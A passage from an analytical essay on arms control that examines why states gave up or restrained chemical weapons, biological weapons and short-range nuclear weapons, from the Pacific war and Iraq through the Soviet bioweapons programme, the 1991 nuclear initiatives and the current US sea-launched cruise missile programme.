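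The Pacific war is the best case for the taboo. Price and Tannenwald say that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that the United States refrained although it faced no threat of retaliation. The claim about retaliation is too strong, because Japan had gas, and until May 1945 an American attack in the Pacific could have given Germany an excuse to start using it in Europe. But high explosive worked poorly against deep caves, and many Americans died clearing them, so a lack of military value does not explain the restraint well. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and said that civilised opinion had outlawed it. American planners nevertheless considered using it in the invasion of Japan, and it is unclear whether the promise would have held, because the war ended first.

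### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used gas extensively against Iran from 1983, after its attempt at a fast-moving war failed. Iranian units sometimes lacked rifles, let alone masks, and Iran could not retaliate on the same scale. The gas helped Iraq stop massed infantry attacks and later open the way for its own attacks. Iran says 60,000 of its soldiers needed treatment. In 1988 Iraqi forces also gassed the Kurdish city of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people.

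Iraq had a weak army and was fighting one that was worse equipped, so its use of chemical weapons is consistent with both Devereaux's argument and the fear of retaliation. The taboo did not stop Iraq, and other governments did little to enforce it. Reagan administration officials even publicly speculated that Iran might have been responsible for Halabja.

The way Iraq talked about gas is better evidence for Price. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as no crueller than artillery, and in the 1920s a US senator argued that it was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq made no such argument. It did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, when it claimed to support the general prohibition and pleaded self-defence. If gas had been an ordinary weapon, Iraq would not have needed these excuses.

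In 1991 Iraq fought a coalition led by the United States and did not use its gas. Saddam Hussein had gassed his own citizens three years earlier, so he probably did not hold back for moral reasons. Gas would have been less effective against the coalition's troops, who had masks and moved quickly, and their governments could have responded with overwhelming force. Either reason would have been enough, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

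Syria's government began using chemical weapons against rebels during the civil war that started in 2011. In August 2013 its forces killed more than 1,000 people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Devereaux attributes the use of gas to the military weakness of President Bashar al-Assad, who was short of soldiers and modern bombs. His alternative was often a barrel packed with explosives and scrap metal, and the people he attacked had no protection against gas.

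Price (2013) argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides denied using gas, and governments began to discuss intervention only after the chemical attacks, although about 100,000 people had already died by other means. Under threat of American strikes, Syria accepted a deal brokered by Russia and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them.

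Price's theory can seem impossible to disprove, since both obedience and violation appear to confirm it. He proposes testing it by looking at how violators justify themselves and how others respond. The reaction in 2013 was much stronger than the reaction to Iraq, but it did not end the attacks. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, found that Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly between 2013 and 2018 (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Russia shielded Syria from further punishment at the UN. Price was right that other governments would not rush to follow Assad's example, though Assad himself seems to have been willing to accept the consequences of breaking the taboo.

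### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is testing the ban on tear gas in combat. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits police to use tear gas, as they do in many countries, but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. This rule helps prevent the kind of escalation seen in the First World War, when armies began with tear gas and were using chlorine within nine months.

The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW (2025) later found CS or related compounds in all the grenades its team had examined from another part of the front. Neither finding showed who had used the gas. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW said its mandate was to establish whether the grenades were on the front line, not where they came from.

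In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation of an attack in September 2024. The investigators used a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of someone dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says this was the first inquiry to tie the gas to Russian forces. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical help. Russia denies using illegal munitions, and its envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

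*Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, describes Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of trenches and then shoot them in the open. If so, gas is useful to them because it makes ordinary weapons more effective. Devereaux's comparison of a ton of gas with a ton of explosives misses the value of using them together. He deliberately leaves out non-lethal agents, but they seem to be where the ban is under most pressure. The United States also used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam and denied that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas.

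Ukraine has no chemical weapons to retaliate with, yet the confirmed cases of chemical use in the war involve tear gas, not nerve agents. In 2024 the US State Department also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but the Kremlin denied it. Nerve agents might not help Russia much against troops with masks, and using them might lead the West to send Ukraine more weapons. The West would react that way largely because it sees nerve agents as evil in a way other weapons are not, so the taboo matters even if nobody in the Russian command shares it.

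Devereaux's argument seems the most important of the three because it explains why strong armies lost so little by giving up gas. It explains less well why armies didn't use gas in the Pacific war, or why governments that use it lie about it. It also doesn't explain why armies kept large stocks of a weapon they had little use for.

### How the United States gave up its stockpile

The United States stopped making lethal chemical weapons in 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced their first use. It kept its existing weapons to deter the Soviet Union, but they deteriorated with age, and some of the army's M55 rockets began to leak. Until 1970, the army disposed of some old munitions by loading them onto ships and sinking the ships at sea.

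In November 1985 Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the whole existing stockpile by September 1994. (The Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* dates the order to 1986, the year in the law's title.) But the law linked the destruction to the purchase of new binary weapons, which were safer to store because their two components were kept apart until use. In 1983 George H. W. Bush, as vice president, had twice broken tied Senate votes in favour of these weapons. Production began in December 1987.

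So the old stockpile was already being phased out before there was any treaty, but the plan was to replace it. The 1985 law was like a navy's decision to scrap an old battleship and build a new one.

Relations with the Soviet Union then improved quickly. On 1 June 1990 Bush, now president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production and reduce each side's stockpile to 5,000 tons by 2002. It never entered into force, but the United States ended its binary programme in 1990. Bush still wanted to keep about 2 percent of the old stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined a worldwide ban. He dropped this condition in May 1991, shortly after the war with Iraq.

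Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

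The US Army had started destroying its weapons in 1990, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. By 2012 it had finished there and at six sites on the mainland, which left about 3,100 tons, roughly a tenth of the original stockpile, in Colorado and Kentucky. Destroying the rest took another eleven years. People who lived near the sites objected to incineration, and Congress made the Defense Department develop other methods. The United States missed the treaty's original deadline of 2007 and an extended one in 2012. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket on 7 July 2023, ahead of a final deadline in September.

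Destroying the weapons added no military capability, and the programme cost roughly $40 billion, against early estimates of less than $2 billion. Task & Purpose, a military news site, described it as several times over budget, which understates the increase.

### What the treaty added

The treaty had little to do with the American decision to destroy the old stockpile. Congress made that decision seven years before governments signed the treaty, and set an earlier deadline than the treaty did. If the treaty had only adopted that plan, it would have been shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

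Without an agreement, though, the United States would probably have kept a smaller and newer arsenal, although the new bomb had performed badly in tests and many members of Congress disliked paying for it. The main argument for binary weapons was that the Soviet Union had chemical weapons too, so they were the kind of weapon described earlier, worth keeping chiefly because a rival has it. The pattern was closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoners' Dilemma. Bush's position fits this well, because he was willing to give up the last 2 percent of the gas once everyone else had joined and he was sure that they would do the same.

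The treaty also covered countries that American law could not. Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons, the largest stockpile in the world. It was short of money in the 1990s, and without the treaty and foreign help paying for destruction, it might have left much of the stockpile in storage for decades. India, Libya, Albania and several other countries declared smaller amounts. The OPCW (2023) has verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons in all, well under half of it American. The treaty has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

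Inspection gave each government a reason to believe that the others were destroying their weapons. It works best on weapons that a government has declared. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it had supposedly handed them over. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed every chemical weapon it had declared. Six months later, someone tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it and has never admitted having Novichok. A small hidden supply is enough for an assassination but far too little for a war. Devereaux points out that an army that wanted to fight with gas again would first have to rebuild its production, which would be much harder to hide.

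## Biological weapons

Biological weapons use germs, or poisons that living things make, to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal gas and said the United States would give up biological weapons entirely, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, whatever other countries did. In 1972 the United States joined the Soviet Union and many other states in signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme into the largest the world has known.

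### The American decision

Nixon had ordered the first full review of the subject in more than 15 years. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence, summarised it in October 1969 and found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could be sure how far a disease would spread. Victims would fall ill too late to affect a battle, and a government might never find out who had attacked it. The staff thought that weapons meant to sicken rather than kill might help against a poor, unprepared enemy that could not hit back, but saw little other use for them.

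Nuclear weapons could already destroy an enemy's cities, and could do so immediately. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told the council on 18 November that a biological attack might take two weeks to make people ill, and retaliation in kind another two weeks. According to the minutes, which Air University has reprinted, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said biological weapons had no deterrent value.

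General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping biological weapons. The stockpile was small, and the agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. The United States also knew very little about what the Soviet Union had. Every other agency wanted to give the weapons up, and Wheeler admitted that the chiefs cared less about them than about gas.

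His point about cost is good. Seven million dollars would not have bought much else, so even a nearly useless weapon might have been worth keeping as insurance. The deciding factor was probably the political damage of keeping it, which the council's staff called unacceptable.

The Vietnam War had drawn attention to American tear gas and herbicides, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army site that was testing nerve agent. Wampler (2001) writes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that the administration urgently wanted to answer growing public criticism. Matthew Meselson, the biologist whose comparison of gas with explosives Devereaux cites, had been Henry Kissinger's colleague at Harvard. He gave Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use.

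Laird also wanted to protect chemical weapons. He complained to the council that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose gas, which he thought did deter. Giving up biological weapons might make it easier to keep chemical ones.

Meselson also argued that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons has nothing to gain from showing poorer countries how to kill on the same scale cheaply, an argument that features prominently in later histories. The council's staff noted that biological weapons were inexpensive and that almost any industrial country could make them, but the review's lists of arguments for and against keeping the weapons do not include the danger of showing others how to make them. Although this was one of the best reasons for giving them up, it was probably a minor one in the decision.

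### Supersession or prudence

Nuclear weapons had superseded biological ones as a way to threaten a rival's population long before 1969, yet the United States had kept developing biological weapons throughout the 24 years it had owned nuclear ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. According to a footnote in the government's own review, tests suggested that commanders could control the weapons' effects in anything short of a strategic attack.

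The officials who gave up biological weapons had a nuclear arsenal, yet they kept chemical weapons. Gas works within minutes or hours, so an army could use it to reply in the same battle, but disease is too slow for that. Nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant for destroying cities, and the slowness of disease made them a poor choice for almost everything else.

Nixon publicly justified giving up biological weapons mainly on grounds of prudence. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The fear was reasonable, but it had applied just as well in 1959. Low military value made the decision easy, and public criticism and a new president explain its timing much better than the fear does.

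The renunciation was not quite complete. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into offensive uses if it was necessary for defence. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the armed forces destroyed their stocks over the next three years. But in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small collection of germs and toxins in violation of the ban.

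### A treaty without inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Members may keep germs and toxins for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on what its owners intend. Unlike the later chemical treaty, the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

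The treaty grew out of a 1969 British draft. The two superpowers removed on-site verification from the draft, according to Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, writing for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. But Kissinger told Nixon in a November 1969 memo that the draft had no on-site verification and relied on the UN to investigate complaints. In any case, American officials doubted that Moscow would accept inspectors, according to Cross (2021).

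The United States had little reason to insist on inspections. It had already given up the weapons, so the treaty did not require it to give up anything more, and Nixon had assured the public in a written statement that the country would be prepared if an enemy cheated. In the earlier model, V was below S for the United States, so it would comply without policing.

The Soviet Union's incentive to comply depended on its own values, though, and the American renunciation made cheating safer. In the model, a state that catches its rival cheating takes its own weapon back up, but the United States was unlikely to do that with a weapon it had just called useless. If p is the chance of detection and q is the chance that the United States would rearm after detecting a violation, a cheat expects V − pqR instead of V − pR. The threshold for honesty, about 57 percent for V=10, S=6 and R=7, then applies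 to pq instead of p. If q is 20 percent, a cheat expects 8.6 even when detection is certain, compared with 6 for honesty. Inspectors could still have deterred cheating, but only if exposure brought some other penalty, such as the loss of trade or of other arms agreements.

### The secret Soviet programme

According to CISSM, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines. Staff could explain away much of what an outsider might see, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar equipment.

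In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. Meselson later led the team that disproved it.

Western governments learned how large the programme was only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand, but the visitors still left convinced that the work had an offensive purpose. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty, and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and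 foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories.

### Why Moscow was not persuaded

Few Soviet documents on the original decision are public, so explanations of it rest heavily on defectors and on what the government did. One likely reason is that Soviet planners were judging weapons they hoped to develop, whereas American officials had assessed the germs they had in the 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a Soviet programme that was to be driven by new and powerful biotechnologies. Even if Americans were right that existing biological weapons were unreliable, Soviet scientists could still promise better ones. They also had an interest in doing so, since the military could pay for laboratories that civilian ministries could not.

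The two countries may also have planned for different wars. A CIA paper for the November 1969 meeting said Soviet doctrine treated chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, for retaliation in a general nuclear war. American officials thought biological weapons would add nothing to such a war. A planner who expected the war to continue after the first nuclear exchange could see some use in a weapon that attacked the survivors and their food.

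Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which reports on a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes false stories that American intelligence spread about a secret US programme. The stories seem to have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. The defensive research that Nixon allowed was also hard to distinguish from weapons work. In January 1970 Kissinger asked his colleagues whether the other side could tell the difference in a similar programme for toxins. An admiral answered that it could not without fairly full inspection.

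Wampler thinks the discovery of the CIA's hidden collection in 1975 probably also encouraged the Soviet programme. It may have done so later, but the Soviets had decided to expand the programme more than three years before the discovery.

Suspicion of the United States alone seems too weak to explain so large a programme. Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), notes that from 1949 Moscow accused the United States of germ attacks all over the world and that every accusation was fabricated, so Moscow's public alarm is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. A government that mainly feared American cheating should have wanted inspectors in American laboratories, but the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection, which would have exposed its own laboratories. It probably wanted the weapons for their own sake, and belief in American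 cheating made the programme easier to justify.

In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the United States, which gave up weapons it did not want. It was deep for the Soviet Union, which promised to give up weapons it did want and broke that promise.

Giving up a weapon because it has little value is stable if rivals share that judgement, or if they can keep the weapon without doing much harm. Soviet leaders did not share that judgement. Nixon had relied on nuclear weapons to limit the danger if rivals kept biological weapons, and in military terms he seems to have been right. The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its programme, and the United States did not go back to making biological weapons when it learned of the programme.

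But that is a narrow idea of harm. Nuclear weapons cannot deter an accident, and an escape like the one at Sverdlovsk could have been far worse with a disease that spreads easily between people. The danger also outlived the Soviet Union. When the money ran out, thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. The United States paid for programmes to keep them and their germ collections away from other buyers.

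### The failed protocol and the current accusations

After the Russian admission, the treaty's members tried to add the verification it lacked. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected cheating. In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

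The doubt was partly justified. A dangerous quantity of a biological weapon is much smaller than a useful quantity of gas, and a small team could make it in an ordinary, undeclared laboratory. But the visits of 1991 suggest that inspectors can learn a good deal about a programme with dozens of sites, even after a clean-up. A defector had helped those inspectors by telling Western governments what to look for. The protocol would probably have missed a small programme but made another one on the Soviet scale harder to hide.

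Its failure left the treaty dependent on national intelligence and voluntary reports. Other agreements have even less oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, finds none at all in nearly 40 percent of the agreements it studies.

In April 2021 the US State Department explicitly assessed for the first time that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the treaty. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, notes that Washington did not formally raise this under the treaty. The biological part of the State Department's compliance report (2025) has separate sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report raised concerns about research in all four countries and said that China had still not disclosed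 details of its past offensive work. These are judgements by one government, based largely on secret evidence.

Russia, for its part, has long claimed that Western-backed laboratories in neighbouring countries do weapons work, a claim that SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, calls disinformation. In May 2026 a Russian ambassador accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* repeats some of these suspicions, but says that the lack of verification is turning the treaty into an arena for political accusations. In *The Unravelling* (2026), Leitenberg says that Russia does not care about either the chemical or the biological weapons treaty.

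Members are still discussing verification. They set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, and according to CBW Events (2026), compliance and verification were among the group's seven topics when its ninth session opened in Geneva in August 2026.

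## Short-range nuclear weapons

Short-range nuclear weapons, also called tactical nuclear weapons, are meant for use against an enemy's troops, ships and aircraft rather than its cities. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them during the Cold War. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev promised to withdraw or destroy most of those that remained. They made these promises without a treaty, and no treaty has taken so many nuclear weapons out of service so quickly.

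### The arsenal

In the 1950s NATO expected the Soviet army to outnumber its own forces in any European war, and nuclear weapons cost less than the extra divisions needed to make up the difference. The US Army's first nuclear gun weighed more than 80 tons. In May 1953 it fired a live 15-kiloton shell, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, across the Nevada desert. Designers soon shrank the warhead to fit ordinary artillery, and the United States built about 2,000 nuclear shells for 8-inch howitzers and another 1,000 for smaller 155 mm guns.

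The smallest launcher, the Davy Crockett, entered service in 1961. Soldiers could fire it from a tripod or a jeep. Its 76-pound projectile exploded with the force of roughly 20 tons of TNT, and the lighter of its two versions had a range of only a mile and a quarter.

Other nuclear weapons made up for poor aim. A fighter pilot in the 1950s had little chance of hitting a bomber with an unguided rocket, but the Genie rocket had a 1.5-kiloton nuclear warhead and could destroy a bomber by exploding near it. The United States built more than 3,000 Genies. The Nike Hercules, an air-defence missile with sites around American cities and in West Germany, could also carry a nuclear warhead. Navies had nuclear depth charges, torpedoes and rockets because a ship's crew often knew only roughly where an enemy submarine was.

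The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at about 7,300 in 1971. The Soviet Union never published its figures, and outside estimates of its short-range arsenal in 1991 run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads.

### Why commanders lost interest

A NATO exercise in 1955, Carte Blanche, simulated 335 nuclear explosions, most of them over West Germany. The organisers estimated that the bombs would have killed or wounded more than five million Germans, not counting fallout. A 155 mm nuclear shell flew about nine miles, so an army retreating through West Germany would also have fired nearly all its nuclear shells at West German soil.

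The weapons also endangered the people who fired them. Radiation from a Davy Crockett could kill anyone within about a quarter of a mile, the gun was inaccurate, and the wind could carry fallout back over the crew. American submariners joked that their nuclear torpedo would destroy both the target and the submarine that fired it.

Nuclear shells were also difficult to keep both secure and ready for use. In a fast-moving battle, a shell was useful only if an artillery unit had it close by and was free to fire it. But governments feared theft, accidents and unauthorised use, so the army kept the shells in guarded depots and, from the 1960s, fitted many nuclear weapons with coded locks. Only the president could authorise the weapons' use. Army planners allowed about a day for a request to go up from the front and an answer to come back, by which time the tanks would have moved. The depots also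 needed thousands of guards and were obvious targets for a Soviet attack.

Meanwhile, conventional weapons became accurate enough to hit many of the same targets. The explosive yield needed to destroy a given target by blast grows roughly with the cube of the distance by which the weapon misses. Suppose a weapon that typically misses a bridge by 200 metres needs a yield of one kiloton to destroy it. A guided weapon that misses by 10 metres, a twentieth as far, needs 1/8,000 of that yield, or the equivalent of 125 kilograms of TNT.

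This calculation is crude, and a guided bomb can't replace a nuclear one against a target that is deeply buried or spread over several square miles. But many of the targets for nuclear artillery were bridges, headquarters and missile launchers. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, said that new conventional weapons were approaching weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness.

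The United States had given up many short-range nuclear weapons by 1991. The army retired the Davy Crockett in 1971. NATO decided in 1979 to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe, and in 1983 to withdraw another 1,400. By the end of the 1980s the United States had retired its last Genies, nuclear Nike Hercules missiles and nuclear land mines, and the navy was getting rid of its nuclear anti-submarine rockets. None of these decisions depended on the Soviet Union doing the same. But the army was still interested in nuclear artillery. It fielded a new 8-inch shell in the 1980s and was developing a new 155 mm one until Bush cancelled it in 1990.

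### The announcements of 1991

Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1989 to 1993, writes in his memoir *My American Journey* that his staff recommended scrapping nuclear artillery. They thought the shells were troublesome, expensive to modernise and pointless now that conventional weapons were so accurate. The army objected, partly because the artillery saw nuclear shells as a source of prestige. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff also objected, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney rejected the proposal.

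In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, it led Bush and his advisers to reconsider ideas that experts had discussed for years. The Soviet army kept short-range warheads in several republics that were moving towards independence, and nobody in Washington knew who would end up controlling them. Bush asked for proposals and announced the results on television on 27 September. Gorbachev replied on 5 October.

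| Short-range weapons | Bush's announcement | Gorbachev's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for land-based missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Nuclear land mines | None left in service | Destroy all |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None left in service | Withdraw from the troops, destroy some |
| Weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy some | Withdraw all, destroy some |
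| Bombs and missiles for other aircraft | Keep | Keep, but store them if the United States does the same |

In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia. He also said Russia would destroy a third of its short-range naval warheads and half of its short-range warheads for air-defence missiles and aircraft.

The American part covered about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the Lance, a short-range missile. The navy also brought home about 500 weapons from its ships and submarines. The United States had removed its last nuclear weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991, and NATO cut the number of American nuclear bombs in Europe by about half, to roughly 700. By May 1992 all the short-range warheads in the other former Soviet republics had reached Russia. Dismantling took much longer, and the United States took apart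 its last nuclear shell only in 2003.

Negotiating a treaty would have taken too long. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two presidents had signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate, and it was unclear whether the Soviet government would last through another negotiation.

Limits on short-range weapons were also much harder to verify. Inspectors under START could count missiles and bombers, but a howitzer meant to fire nuclear shells looks the same as one meant to fire only conventional shells. Inspectors would have had to enter storage bunkers and warships to count the warheads themselves, and the US Navy refused even to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons.

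In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's measures, if carried out, would destroy almost 75 percent of Soviet short-range warheads. But the agency doubted that he could carry them out and expected Moscow to ask for American help, according to the Center for History and New Media, which has published an excerpt from the assessment. The United States later paid for secure railway wagons and containers for Russian warheads, but its officials never watched Russia dismantle a warhead.

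### How much the announcements changed

Very little in Bush's speech was new. The National Security Archive (2016), which has published declassified records of the episode, notes that he took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. When the two met at Malta in 1989, Gorbachev had suggested removing short-range nuclear weapons from both navies, and Bush was not interested. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bush's National Security Adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. NATO had already called for talks on eliminating short-range nuclear weapons from Europe.

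By 1991 the American nuclear shells and Lance missiles in western Germany had few targets left. Germany had reunified in October 1990, and the weapons could reach little except eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, which had got rid of its communist government. In the earlier model, V had fallen close to zero. The United States would probably have scrapped these weapons within a few years whatever the Soviet Union did, and Bush ordered the cuts before he knew how Gorbachev would respond.

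The announcements probably made more difference to the Soviet arsenal than to the American one. Soviet generals had been less willing to give up their weapons, and Bush's speech let Gorbachev present the cuts as an exchange rather than a surrender. But Gorbachev also had reason to worry about losing control of the warheads, so he might have withdrawn some of them anyway.

The timing also mattered, because if Bush had waited another three months, he would have had to deal with several new governments that had Soviet warheads on their territory. Ukraine suspended its shipments of short-range warheads to Russia for a few weeks in March 1992. It returned the last of its long-range warheads only in 1996, after bargaining for compensation and security assurances.

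Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* says that unilateral arms control "turned out not to be an oxymoron", contrary to the encyclopedia entry quoted earlier. But the United States kept its bombs in Europe, the short-range weapons its allies cared about most, and Russia kept thousands of naval, air-defence and air-launched warheads. Gorbachev had offered to go further and destroy all short-range naval weapons if the United States did too, but Bush did not accept. For the United States, at least, the cuts were shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

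### What Russia kept

Russia says it has cut its short-range arsenal by three-quarters since Soviet times. The American government estimates that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these warheads, compared with about 200 American ones.

Since 2004, American officials have said that Russia has not kept all of its promises. Their main complaint is about nuclear warheads for short-range land-based missiles. Gorbachev and Yeltsin both promised to eliminate these warheads. Russia has since fielded the Iskander, a missile of this type that can carry a nuclear warhead. Russia denies breaking its promises.

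NATO first relied on these weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks, but the military balance has since reversed. In the 1990s Russia lost its allies and much of its army, while NATO gained new members and had far more precision weapons. In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It now refuses to negotiate over its short-range weapons, saying it needs them to offset NATO's conventional superiority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025).

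So V rose for Russia while it was falling for the United States, which makes a new bargain difficult. The United States has few short-range weapons left to trade, and Russia most fears NATO's conventional forces, which NATO won't give up. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin said Russia had moved short-range nuclear warheads to Belarus, from which it had withdrawn such warheads in 1992. During its war in Ukraine, Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons but has not done so.

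### The return of the sea-launched cruise missile

The US Navy first put a nuclear version of its Tomahawk cruise missile on surface ships and attack submarines in the mid-1980s. The missile had a range of about 1,550 miles and counted as "short-range" only because the treaties on long-range weapons did not limit it. The navy had taken the missiles off its vessels by mid-1992. It gave up nuclear weapons on surface ships, but it stored the missiles and kept the option of returning them to submarines. In 2010 President Barack Obama's administration decided that the missile was redundant because the United States had other ways to protect its allies with nuclear weapons. The navy finished retiring it in 2013.

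Five years later the first Trump administration proposed a new sea-based nuclear missile. It wanted a less powerful weapon for regional conflicts and a response to a missile that Russia had deployed in violation of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which covered only land-based missiles. The administration hoped the new missile would give Russia a reason to negotiate over short-range weapons, but so far it has not.

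The Biden administration tried to cancel the project in 2022. The navy had already put low-yield warheads on some of its long-range submarine missiles, and the administration argued that these were enough. It also said that nuclear missiles on attack submarines would leave less room for conventional ones and make training and maintenance harder. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that the missile and its warhead would cost $10 billion by 2032, not counting later production.

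Congress funded the missile anyway, providing $25 million for 2023 and $130 million for 2024, and ordered the Pentagon to have it operational by September 2034. In July 2025 it added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, a defence law passed that December authorised another $210 million and required the Pentagon to deliver a limited number of missiles two years earlier, by September 2032.

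Supporters of the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile think a president needs a credible response if Russia or China uses a small nuclear weapon in a regional war. Bombers have to fly from the United States or from bases an enemy could attack, whereas a submarine can wait nearby unseen and needs no ally's permission. Mauroni (2026), in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, questions the need for such a quick response and doubts that American bombers would fail to deter China just because they needed a day or two. He also expects any limited nuclear war to escalate to attacks on cities, whichever weapon the United States used.

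The programme is moving quickly. The admiral in charge of it told Congress that it had entered its technology development phase in December 2025, four months early (Wolfe, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, 2026). The navy plans to put the missile on its *Virginia*-class attack submarines, and has also named the Trump-class battleship to carry it. In September 2026 it awarded five agreements for prototype missiles and launch canisters, with the work due by the end of 2027 (Naval Today, *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes*, 2026). Raytheon, one of the companies, announced its agreement on 24 November. Kadlec (2026), who directs the staff of the Nuclear Weapons Council, told Congress in April that the Pentagon is also developing other nuclear weapons for regional wars.

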